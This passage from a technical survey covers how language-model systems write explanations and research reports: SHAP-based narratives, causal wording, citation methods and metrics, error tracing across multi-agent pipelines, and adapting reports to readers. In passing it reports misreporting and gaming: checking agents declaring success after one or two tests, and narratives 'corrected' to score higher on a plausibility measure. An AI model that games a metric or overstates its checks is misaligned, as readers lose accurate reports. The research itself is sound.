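Retrieved medical knowledge could encourage sign errors. The table of thresholds also lists the direction in which each measurement normally pushes the risk. If the prediction model has learned an unusual direction for a measurement, the retrieved text gives the writer a reason to "correct" it. One of NEURON's plausibility measures gives credit for agreement with the expected direction, so the corrected narrative could score higher than the faithful one. The prediction model may well be wrong in such a case, but then the doctor needs to know that it relied on an unusual relationship.

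Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the system added unsupported information despite strict instructions. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed otherwise. They plan to test the narratives with clinicians.

A well-written explanation may not help readers make better judgments. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested highly rated narratives about forecasts of a household's electricity use in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 standing in for readers. In one task, the models had to estimate how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's past accuracy, and 39.2% when they also had the narrative, which is not a significant difference. The narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks,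 but they raised the stand-ins' stated confidence, apparently because of the extra text rather than its content. People may react differently, so the result is a reason to test with real readers.

### From "the model used this" to "this caused it"

A narrative can score 100% on value, sign and rank and still make claims that the SHAP values don't support. Claude Sonnet 4.6's letter to the applicant with the 48-month loan scored 100% on all three. It also advised asking for a smaller amount, because the requested 5,096 marks was nearly double the average among approved applicants. But the amount wasn't among the three features whose SHAP values the model had received, so the model had no information about whether the amount had raised the predicted risk.

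Its main advice was to ask for a loan of about 18 months. Three different claims could lie behind that advice, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The 48-month term raised the model's estimate of your risk. | A SHAP value |
| With an 18-month term, the model would have estimated a lower risk. | A new run of the model with 18 months |
| A shorter term would make you less likely to default. | An experiment, or a causal analysis with stated assumptions |

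A SHAP value isn't enough to support the second claim because it averages over many combinations of features and compares the applicant with a reference group. The system could easily rerun the credit model and store the result as a new record before the letter is written.

The third claim is about people rather than the credit model. Applicants who ask for long loans may have less money to begin with, and the higher monthly payments of a shorter loan could then make them more likely to default. Sarpong and Commey write that most such methods measure associations, and that interpreting the results causally requires assumptions that researchers rarely state and that are true even less often.

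The sign of a SHAP value can also mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a case in which the outcome being predicted and a second variable both affect a third. Suppose a model predicts infection from body temperature and recent exercise. Infection and exercise each raise body temperature. If a patient has a high temperature but has just been running, the model lowers its estimate of infection, because the run may explain the temperature. Exercise then gets a negative SHAP value, but it would be wrong to write that exercise protected the patient from infection. Similarly, temperature gets a positive value, but this doesn't mean that cooling the patient would cure an infection.

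*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to account for such relationships by estimating them from the data and adjusting the values. The results depend on whether these estimates are right, so the report should state the estimated relationships.

A writing system can prevent many of these errors by storing the permitted wording with each result. For a SHAP value, the system could permit "raised the model's estimate" and rule out "caused", "protected" and "would improve your chances" unless another record supports them. Claim-locked reporting could include these rules in its list of permitted claims.

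The right wording for a result depends on where the number came from. Suppose a model trained on old patient records gave the hospital's follow-up calls a SHAP value of −2 percentage points. Nurses might have reached mainly the healthier patients, so the report could say only that the model predicted fewer readmissions for patients who had received calls. Record A3 also shows a difference of −2.0 points, but the hospital chose at random who received calls, so the report can describe this difference as an estimated effect of the calls, as long as it adds that the interval includes zero.

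## Citing retrieved sources when several agents share the work

To check the 15.0% that the hospital's report takes from the earlier trial, a reader needs a citation to the trial's abstract. In a deep research agent, one model may read the abstract, another may condense it into a note, and a third may write the sentence. At each step the citation can get lost or end up on the wrong claim.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

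A model can cite as it writes, adding a passage's label after each sentence, or a second pass can attach citations to a finished draft. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing during writing takes only one pass but relies on the model to follow the format precisely. A second pass works with models not trained to cite, but it needs more computation.

*Camyla* (2026) describes a system that writes papers on medical image analysis and leaves citation placeholders in the draft. A citation agent reads the 200 characters around each placeholder, searches a database of academic papers, and compares the best match's title and abstract with that text. In a manual check of 40 papers, fewer than 5% of the inserted citations were only loosely related to the claim. But a title and abstract often can't confirm a specific statement, so even a closely related paper may not support the sentence.

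Adding citations in a second pass works badly if the draft wasn't written from sources. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had GPT-3.5 answer factual questions from five passages and cite them as it wrote. The cited passages fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When the model answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the figure was 26.7%.

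Later studies disagree about which order is better. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested both with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On Gao and colleagues' questions, the best system that cited afterwards included 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for the best one that cited while writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but covered fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%). The systems also differed in other ways, so timing may not explain these gaps. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) isolates timing better, by removing the citations from finished answers and adding new ones with a fixed rule. This improved the citations only when the original model had cited badly, and made them worse when it had cited well.

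It therefore makes sense for a capable model writing from retrieved passages to cite as it writes and use the second pass as a check. *Nomad* (2026) includes a prompt for such a check, in which an auditor compares every citation with the cited content, replaces or removes those that don't support the claim, and adds missing ones. If the auditor finds no support for a claim, it leaves the claim uncited. A report writer should delete or flag the claim instead, so that the least reliable sentences don't stay in the report unmarked.

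### How a citation can fail

A citation may point to a source that doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that scholarly papers contained at least 146,932 invented references in 2025. A citation can also point to a real source that doesn't support the claim, such as a page of national readmission statistics cited for the effect of follow-up calls. Or the source may support only part of the sentence. If the earlier trial's abstract gives its two readmission rates and the report adds that nurses made the calls, the citation supports only the rates.

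Readers can easily notice a dead link, but citations that don't support the claim are much more common. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least 94% of each model's links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. The test was strict because it counted uncertain cases as failures and applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover.

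When Onweller and colleagues allowed more searching by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages.

### Citation recall and precision

*Citation recall* measures how much of the text its citations support, and *citation precision* measures how many of the citations are useful:

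citation recall = statements that their cited sources fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Gao and colleagues automated both with a model that judges whether one text supports another. A sentence counts toward recall if its cited passages, joined together, support all of it. A citation c on sentence s is irrelevant if

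φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

C is the set of passages cited for the sentence, and φ is 1 if those passages support the sentence and 0 if they don't. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. A citation counts toward precision if the cited passages fully support its sentence and the citation isn't irrelevant.

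Suppose the hospital's background section has ten sentences:

| Sentence | Needs a citation? | Citations | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | No | 0 | An introduction and a transition |
| 3, 4, 5 | Yes | 1 each | Each source supports its sentence |
| 6 | Yes | 2 | The sources support the sentence only in combination |
| 7 | Yes | 2 | One source supports the sentence, the other is irrelevant |
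| 8 | Yes | 1 | The source supports half of the sentence |
| 9 | Yes | 1 | The source doesn't exist |
| 10 | Yes | 0 | The citation is missing |

Eight sentences need a citation and five have full support, so recall is 5/8, or 62.5%. Of the nine citations, six count (three in sentences 3 to 5, two in sentence 6 and one in sentence 7), so precision is 6/9, or 67%. The two measures need to appear together because a section with only the citation in sentence 3 would have 100% precision but 12.5% recall.

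Scores from different studies may not be comparable. Gao and colleagues count every sentence when they calculate recall, because nearly all sentences in their data needed a citation. Their method would lower recall here to 5/10. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives full marks to sentences that don't need a citation, which raises recall to at least 7/10, and its three-point scale for support could add partial credit for sentence 8. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the original precision rule. The extra source in sentence 7 would count as irrelevant even if it confirmed half of the sentence.

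### A claim's path through three agents

In a common arrangement, a *searcher* retrieves pages and extracts or summarizes their content, a *researcher* combines the results into notes, and the orchestrator assembles the final report. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares badly divided work to a "telephone game", in which each handoff loses some information.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) follows claims through AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia. In one case, the searcher summarized articles about a new US Space Force office that coordinates work between the Earth and the moon. It added that the office would put tracking data into joint databases, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated this in its notes and attached links to two of the articles. The orchestrator then wrote that there were "plans to integrate tracking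 data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases" and cited three articles. Both later agents reproduced their input accurately, so comparing the report with the notes would not have exposed the error.

Summarizing can also make invented details harder to spot. Another researcher agent invented commands for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service and linked them to the real documentation. The orchestrator summarized them as "scheduled bounds on node pools" and kept the link. A reader could have tried the invented commands and seen them fail, but the summary is too vague to test.

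### Finding the agent that introduced an error

Hirsch and colleagues' method checks each agent's output against the input that this agent received. GPT-5 mini acts as the judge and tests one sentence at a time:

1. It copies out every part of the input that supports the sentence. If these parts together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It removes the parts that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
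3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the parts whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these aren't enough, the error is *insufficient citations*.

For example, a researcher's note might cite the earlier trial for its two readmission rates and add, without a citation, that nurses made the calls. If the orchestrator writes that doctors made the calls, that is a hallucination. If it writes that nurses made them, it relies on uncited input. If it gives the two rates without a citation, that is uncited output. If it cites only the national statistics for those rates, the citation is insufficient.

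To trace an error in the final report, the method first tests the orchestrator's sentence. If that sentence passes, the method tests the sentence from the agent that wrote the supporting text. It continues until an agent fails or it reaches the original document.

Two people independently labeled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method gave the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa was 0.62 between the method and the people, and 0.71 between the two people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. About a quarter of the method's labels may be wrong, so the method is better at finding a system's weak points than at judging a single sentence.

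Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions, with up to ten sentences or snippets per agent for each question:

| System | Agent | Model | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets from one document | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several documents | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
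| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets from one document | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one document | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one document | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
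| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Agents that worked from one document at a time made few mistakes, even with a model as small as GPT-5 nano, but agents that combined documents made many more. The test for snippets was easier, since the method checked only whether extracting them from a document had removed necessary context, but summaries of single documents also did well.

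In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors were traced to the orchestrator, although its mistake rate was less than half the researcher's. One reason is that the orchestrator writes every sentence of the final report. The tracing method also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that failed. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method counts the error only against the orchestrator.

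About 70% of the errors at AI-Q's orchestrator were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. At MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% were citation mistakes, and some of its reports cited the identifiers of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, often invented statistics with a real source attached. Hirsch and colleagues think the models' ability explains the difference, but they didn't test this by running the same system with different models.

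They then tried two changes to AI-Q, separately, on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added a line to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
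| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points without lowering quality. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger. After the instruction, uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation mistakes overall fell only from 70% to 60%. The remaining citation mistakes were mostly sentences that relied on uncited input or had incomplete citations.

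### How far an altered figure travels

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a four-agent pipeline so they would know where each error started. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text.

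Right after the researcher finished, code altered 346 figures, two or three for each of 140 questions. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

The paper illustrates the effect with the figure for Boeing's costs, which mistakenly changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the text because it has no filings to check it against. By then, correcting the $71.2 billion isn't enough, because the growth rate and its explanation are also wrong.

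Without seeing the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final text. A program that compared numbers with reference values flagged 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively. Some altered figures had probably been dropped before the final text, which would explain part of the decline.

A second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role, varied when code checked each number against a reference value. When the check ran between agents, it also passed the next agent a note with the correction.

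| When the check ran | Altered figures that survived | Reports free of altered figures | Consistency score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their final check could detect errors but couldn't correct them, so it had little chance of reducing the number that remained. A check that sends the report back for revision might do much better. The experiment supports correcting figures early, since the check that followed the researcher's step flagged 75.4% of the altered figures and all three checks together flagged 76.9%.

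The check before the reviewer flagged only 10.7% of the altered figures, but earlier checks had already removed most of them, and only 24.6% were still in the writer's text. The paper still presents the 10.7% as evidence that errors are almost impossible to catch once they are part of a narrative.

Of the 266 figures that the checks flagged, one was a false alarm. In 87 cases the next agent removed the incorrect figure but didn't insert the correct one, and these gaps probably explain the lower consistency score. Code that inserts the stored value, as SymGen does, would avoid such gaps.

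### Losing the judgment about a source

A citation can pass every check described so far and still give a false impression of the evidence. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) describes a set of web pages that all give 1204 as the founding year of the fictional Veramoor. Each page relies on another, and the chain ends at one anonymous forum post whose writer was guessing. A sentence that cites all the pages would have perfect recall and precision, but the pages are not independent evidence.

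Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 cases of this kind and 96 comparison cases with independent primary records. Asked directly about the sources, GPT-4o recognized 97 of the 100 weak cases. It then summarized the pages and answered from that summary alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's judgment of the sources to the summary as a labeled field reduced that number to 3.

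The judgment can also come from a stronger model. With labels from Claude Opus 4.8, four older OpenAI models presented none of the weak claims as established and accepted all the well-supported ones. But when Jiao and colleagues supplied wrong labels, the models followed them in 159 of 164 cases, so the labeling model has to be reliable. Each test also passed along only one claim, while a researcher's note may contain dozens.

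### Addresses that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether cited web addresses worked. They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and called it *stale* if the archive had a copy and *hallucinated* if it had none.

By this definition, ten systems from 2024 and 2025 hallucinated between 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) and 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent) of their addresses. OpenAI's deep research agent hallucinated 3.5%, and another 6.6% of its addresses were stale. The remedy for stale addresses is a fresher search index, whereas hallucinated addresses are ones the model wrote without retrieving them. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before anyone archived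 it would count as hallucinated, which pushes the figures up.

One correction method gives the model a small program called urlhealth. The model submits each web address, and the program classifies it as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. The model then replaces or removes bad addresses and can check again. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5 nano, 7.5% still didn't work after correction, because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

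These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of addresses that the program couldn't classify, often because a site blocked automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of all cited addresses would be dead.

### Design choices

The first choice is whether to use several agents. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, and that some teams got equally good results by improving one agent's prompt. A short report based on a few documents may need only one agent.

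If the work does need several agents, the searcher should pass on exact snippets, since these were among the most reliable outputs in Hirsch and colleagues' tests. A researcher's notes can still help to organize the material, but the orchestrator should write from the snippets. In the hospital's case, the searcher could pass on this record for the earlier trial:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | P3 |
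| Address | Copied by code from the search result |
| Snippet | The sentences with the two rates and the numbers of patients |
| Type of source | First-hand report of a randomized trial |
| Independent sources for the claim | 1 |

The orchestrator writes only the label and code turns it into the address, as in Câmara and colleagues' system. This prevents invented addresses without checking them afterwards. The last two fields preserve the judgment about the source.

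Limiting what the model can cite also helps. *DeepSurvey* (2026) assigns papers to each section before writing, so that the model works from a small set, and checks the citations after every paragraph. If a citation fails, the system rewrites the paragraph using a record of the error. Code should compare computed numbers with the result records at the first handoff, before another agent calculates anything from those numbers.

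A separate agent can check whether the cited snippets support the sentences that cite them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Research feature has a subagent for citations. Anthropic warns that checking agents tend to declare success after one or two tests, so the instructions should require a verdict on every citation.

The check has to run again after every revision. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) had deep research agents revise their own reports, and reports by OpenAI's agent lost an average of 11.2 citations and 7.0 supported claims each. After another agent, Sonar DR, reviewed its own work, 68% of its reports contained no citations.

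## Fitting the report to the reader's expertise

The hospital's statistician wants to check the analysis behind a result, and the manager of the ward that would make the follow-up calls has to use the same result to decide whether the calls are worth the nurses' time. One paragraph is unlikely to suit both, so the system can write a version for each from the same result records.

### What may change with the reader

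The writer can adapt the vocabulary, order, depth, background and the way numbers are presented to the reader's expertise. A result's direction, size, uncertainty, scope (which patients and what period it covers) and limitations have to stay the same, because a reader who is missing one of them may make a different decision.

The statistician's version could read:

> The trial randomized patients 1:1 to follow-up calls or no calls. The 30-day readmission rate was 7.0% (84/1,200) with calls and 9.0% (108/1,200) without, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% CI −4.2 to +0.2, unpooled normal approximation). The relative difference was −22% (95% CI −41% to +2%). Both intervals include zero. The analysis counts only readmissions to this hospital.

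The ward manager's version could read:

> The trial doesn't settle whether follow-up calls keep patients from coming back. Of every 1,000 patients who got calls, 70 were back in this hospital within 30 days, compared with 90 of every 1,000 who didn't. That is 20 fewer, but the true effect could be anything from 42 fewer to 2 more. If it is 20 fewer, your staff would have to call about 50 patients to prevent one return. These figures don't include patients who went to a different hospital.

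| Element | Statistician | Ward manager | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Design first | Conclusion first | Yes |
| Vocabulary | "Randomized", "95% CI" | Everyday words | Yes |
| Form of the numbers | Percentages and counts | Patients per 1,000 | Yes |
| Depth | Interval method and relative difference | Neither | Yes |
| Background | None | What the result means for staff time | Yes |
| Direction | Fewer readmissions with calls | The same | No |
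| Size | 2.0 percentage points | 20 per 1,000 | No |
| Uncertainty | −4.2 to +0.2 points | 42 fewer to 2 more per 1,000 | No |
| Scope | This trial's patients, within 30 days | The same | No |
| Limitation | Only returns to this hospital count | The same | No |

If the report gave figures per 100 patients, rounding to whole numbers would turn the upper end of the interval from 0.2 into 0, and the manager wouldn't learn that the data are also compatible with a small increase. Code should convert and round the figures and store these steps as records, like any other calculation.

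### Finding out who is reading

A reader profile is what the system has been told or has inferred about the reader's knowledge and purpose. The simplest source is a stated role, such as the background paragraph in a RAGTIME request. Users can state a role in seconds, and it usually reveals their purpose, but it is only a rough guide to their knowledge, since some ward managers, for example, have studied statistics. The writing model may also make little use of the role. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), adding information about the recommender system to the prompt changed reading ease more than stating the user's expertise did. The model also invented tastes for the user when the prompt contained nothing about them.

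Guessing the reader's level from the wording of the request works badly, because anyone can paste in a question full of technical terms. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) had GPT-4o rate a questioner's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". Repeated runs on the same question often produced different answers. In later tests, which also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, methods that involved no questions to the user found the right level 16% to 22% of the time, about as often as a random pick from the five levels would.

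Cao and Huang's own system, PASSING, asks the user questions before it answers. It keeps a form with five entries, including what the user knows and how the user makes decisions, and chooses questions that fill the gaps. It asked 1.2 questions on average and found the right level in 77% to 87% of cases with simulated users and 56% to 77% with people. But the people were acting out a level that Cao and Huang had assigned them, with a list of concepts to know at that level, so the test doesn't show how well PASSING identifies the level of people who misjudge their own knowledge.

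A questionnaire collects more information about a reader at once. For *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 American adults without medical training about their health knowledge, interests and reading habits, and had language models summarize medical research for them. GPT-5.2's summaries covered 42.5% of the readers' questions when the prompt contained no information about the reader, and 56.4% when it included the survey answers. Retrieving the same reader's earlier requests for information gave 53.3%, and retrieving a similar reader's gave 52.2%. It is less clear which survey questions are worth asking. Education, health literacy and familiarity with the topic did not predict how much a reader's comprehension improved with personalized summaries, although 50 people are too few to rule out moderate effects.

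If the system knows nothing about the reader, writing too simply may be the bigger risk. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) analyzed 25,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The assistant answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of them, and these answers were associated with a better user experience whatever the user's level. Answers below the user's level were associated with a worse experience, especially for complex tasks. But a satisfied user hasn't necessarily understood the answer. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), simpler machine-written summaries clearly helped readers least familiar with the topic and made little difference to those who knew it well.

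### MySQA: a profile from the reader's papers

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents MyScholarQA, or MySQA, a deep research system that learns about researchers from papers they choose. A language model reads the papers and writes the same number of statements about each of the user's knowledge, research style, writing style, audience and positions. Each statement cites the papers it is based on, and the user can edit it or switch it off.

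When the user asks a question, MySQA proposes *actions*, which are changes to the planned report, such as adding a section on metrics or skipping basic terms. It bases some actions on the profile and others on the question alone, in case the question concerns a field that is new to the user. The user picks which actions to keep. MySQA then uses them to write its search terms and the report, and highlights the text where it applied each one.

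Balepur and colleagues first tested the system on simulated users, which they created by pairing research questions with sets of papers by computer scientists. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the profiles, 97.1% of the statements in them were consistent with the papers they cited. The judge chose the personalized actions over the generic ones more than 91% of the time. The finished reports covered 91.4% of the expected content, compared with 88.9% for the system that MySQA extends. However, 16% to 28% of the personalized actions conflicted with the user's question, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 11% of the generic ones.

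Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists while each used the system with five papers and three questions of their own. The participants liked 73% of the outputs they rated. In the rest, the researchers found nine common problems that none of the automatic measures had detected. The percentages show how often each problem occurred among the disliked outputs of that type.

| Output | Problem | Frequency |
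|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of a few papers stated as true of the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field presented as personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow, so the report would leave out useful material | 43.8% |
| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
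| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong format or style for the user | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of the chosen action ignored | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt would help the judge catch these problems. They gave four LLM judges the material the users had seen, a definition of each problem and six examples, and asked whether the user would be satisfied. None of the judges did better than they would have done by always giving the more common answer.

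In the interviews, users disliked the follow-up questions that commercial research tools ask, because they had to explain their needs again for every report. They were willing to spend time on a profile that the system would keep, and some wanted even more control. A system could therefore store the profile and ask a short question only when a request concerns a new subject.

When the system failed to highlight any text for an action, some users concluded that the report didn't contain the material. The method also depends on having documents that show what the reader knows, such as a researcher's papers. A ward manager's emails may reveal little about what the manager knows about trials.

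### Where in the process to adapt

The system can apply a profile before it does any research. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the user's request to fit the profile and passes it to an unchanged research agent. This works with commercial tools whose internal steps the user can't alter, but a mistake in the rewritten request affects everything that follows.

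Adapting retrieval to the reader brings in material that only one reader needs, such as a document on how long calls take for the ward manager or the trial protocol for the statistician. Adapting the outline then changes which topics get a section and in what order. Adapting only the writing is easiest, since it just requires adding a profile of the reader to the prompt, but the evidence stays the same for every reader.

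Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research*, tested some of these options. Their system builds a profile from the user's files and uses it to split the request into smaller questions. It searches both the user's files and a public collection, and adapts the structure and tone of the text. They also released a dataset with four tasks, in which a system has to write:

- abstracts for 20 researchers, given the title, keywords and earlier papers
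- long Reddit posts for 20 users, given a summary and earlier posts
- reports for five authors who publish on Substack, a newsletter service
- speech scripts for five speakers

In each task the system's text is compared with what the person really wrote. Three measures count shared wording. An LLM judge then scores comprehensiveness, readability, and how well the content and the presentation fit the person, each out of 10. The table shows the last two scores for the first two tasks:

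| Version | Abstracts, content | Abstracts, presentation | Posts, content | Posts, presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search without a profile | 5.25 | 7.93 | 4.86 | 7.14 |
| The same, with a profile in the prompt | 5.38 | 8.42 | 5.32 | 6.87 |
| Repeated searches of the user's files | 6.04 | 8.79 | 5.78 | 7.95 |
| Full system | 7.82 | 9.51 | 6.29 | 8.51 |

Searching the user's files raised the content score more than adding a profile to the prompt, which supports adapting to the reader before the writing step. But the full system differs from the others in several ways, so the table doesn't show which step helped most. DeepSeek-R1 was both the system's main model and the judge. Commercial research agents often scored higher than the full system on comprehensiveness. On abstracts, for example, Gemini's agent scored 6.10 and the full system scored 5.82.

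The dataset also tests ghostwriting better than explanation, because it scores a text higher for resembling what the user would have written. The ward manager needs a report they couldn't have written themselves. PDR-Bench, another dataset for personalized research, comes closer to testing for this. It pairs the same task with several user profiles and scores each report on its fit to the user, its quality and its factual reliability.

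The last option is to finish and check one expert version and then rewrite it for other readers. A program can compare each rewrite with the original claim by claim. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that makes this comparison while improving its own prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro splits the original into separate claims, looks for each in the simplified text, and lists anything new. The error score counts 4 points for a false addition, 2 for a lost claim and 1 for a loss of detail. Another model scores readability, and the system revised the prompt over 824 rounds to raise readability and lower the error score.

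Rewriting the expert version for other readers is the easiest way to keep the versions consistent, but the rewrite can't use documents that the expert version left out. If the simpler version needs an explanation of readmission rates and the expert version has none, the model may supply one from its parameters. A sensible compromise is to search for everything any of the readers will need, decide on the claims and their numbers once, and write each version from those claims.

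### Writing to a chosen reading level

Some systems let the user ask for a school grade instead of describing a reader. They usually measure the result with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

In *Combining Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation with LLMs for Reading Content Recommendations*, Kim and Maciag (2026) asked three models to answer 30 questions at grade levels from 2 to 12, with and without web search. The models were Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all small or older. Retrieval raised groundedness as judged by GPT-4.1 by 26 to 35 percentage points. Some rise is expected, because the judge checks whether an answer rests on retrieved facts.

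The models had more trouble with the grade level. With retrieval, they matched it exactly for only about 10% of the questions and came within two grades for about half. Kim and Maciag suggest that retrieved documents introduce long technical terms, which make the answer better supported but raise its grade level. That is plausible, but they report grade levels only for answers written with retrieval, so their results don't test this explanation.

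Another approach is to let the reader change the level. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, built a chat interface with a five-position slider. A research system writes a report on the topic, and GPT-5 mini rewrites it for five readers, from a college student to a senior researcher. When the user moves the slider, the interface shows another version and highlights the sentences that differ most. Of 16 participants, most of them from universities, 13 valued this control. The slider helps when someone wants a simple definition of one term and full detail on the next, which can't be predicted from a fixed profile. But 10 participants wanted the levels to be more distinct.

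Panigrahi and August then had several models write answers to 98 scientific questions at five levels each, starting from answers written by experts. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, and counted facts and characters. All three measures were supposed to rise from each level to the next. They repeated the test with readers further apart in expertise, from a child to an expert. The table shows how often the measures rose at all four steps.

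| Model | Jargon, college to senior researcher | All three measures | Jargon, child to expert | All three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.1% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.7% | 14.3% | 60.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 45.9% | 17.4% | 79.6% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 6.1% | 46.9% | 16.3% |

The test is strict because one wrong step fails the whole set, and models from late 2026 may do better. The step from college student to junior PhD student usually worked, but later steps were much less reliable. GPT-4 also blurred neighboring levels in *ELI-Why* (2025), where its explanations for elementary and high school readers resembled each other more than they resembled those for graduate students. Two or three widely spaced levels will probably serve readers better than five close ones.

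A longer version isn't always harder to read. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the term "meta-reason" in simple language, which made the text longer but reduced the jargon.

### Whether the reader understood

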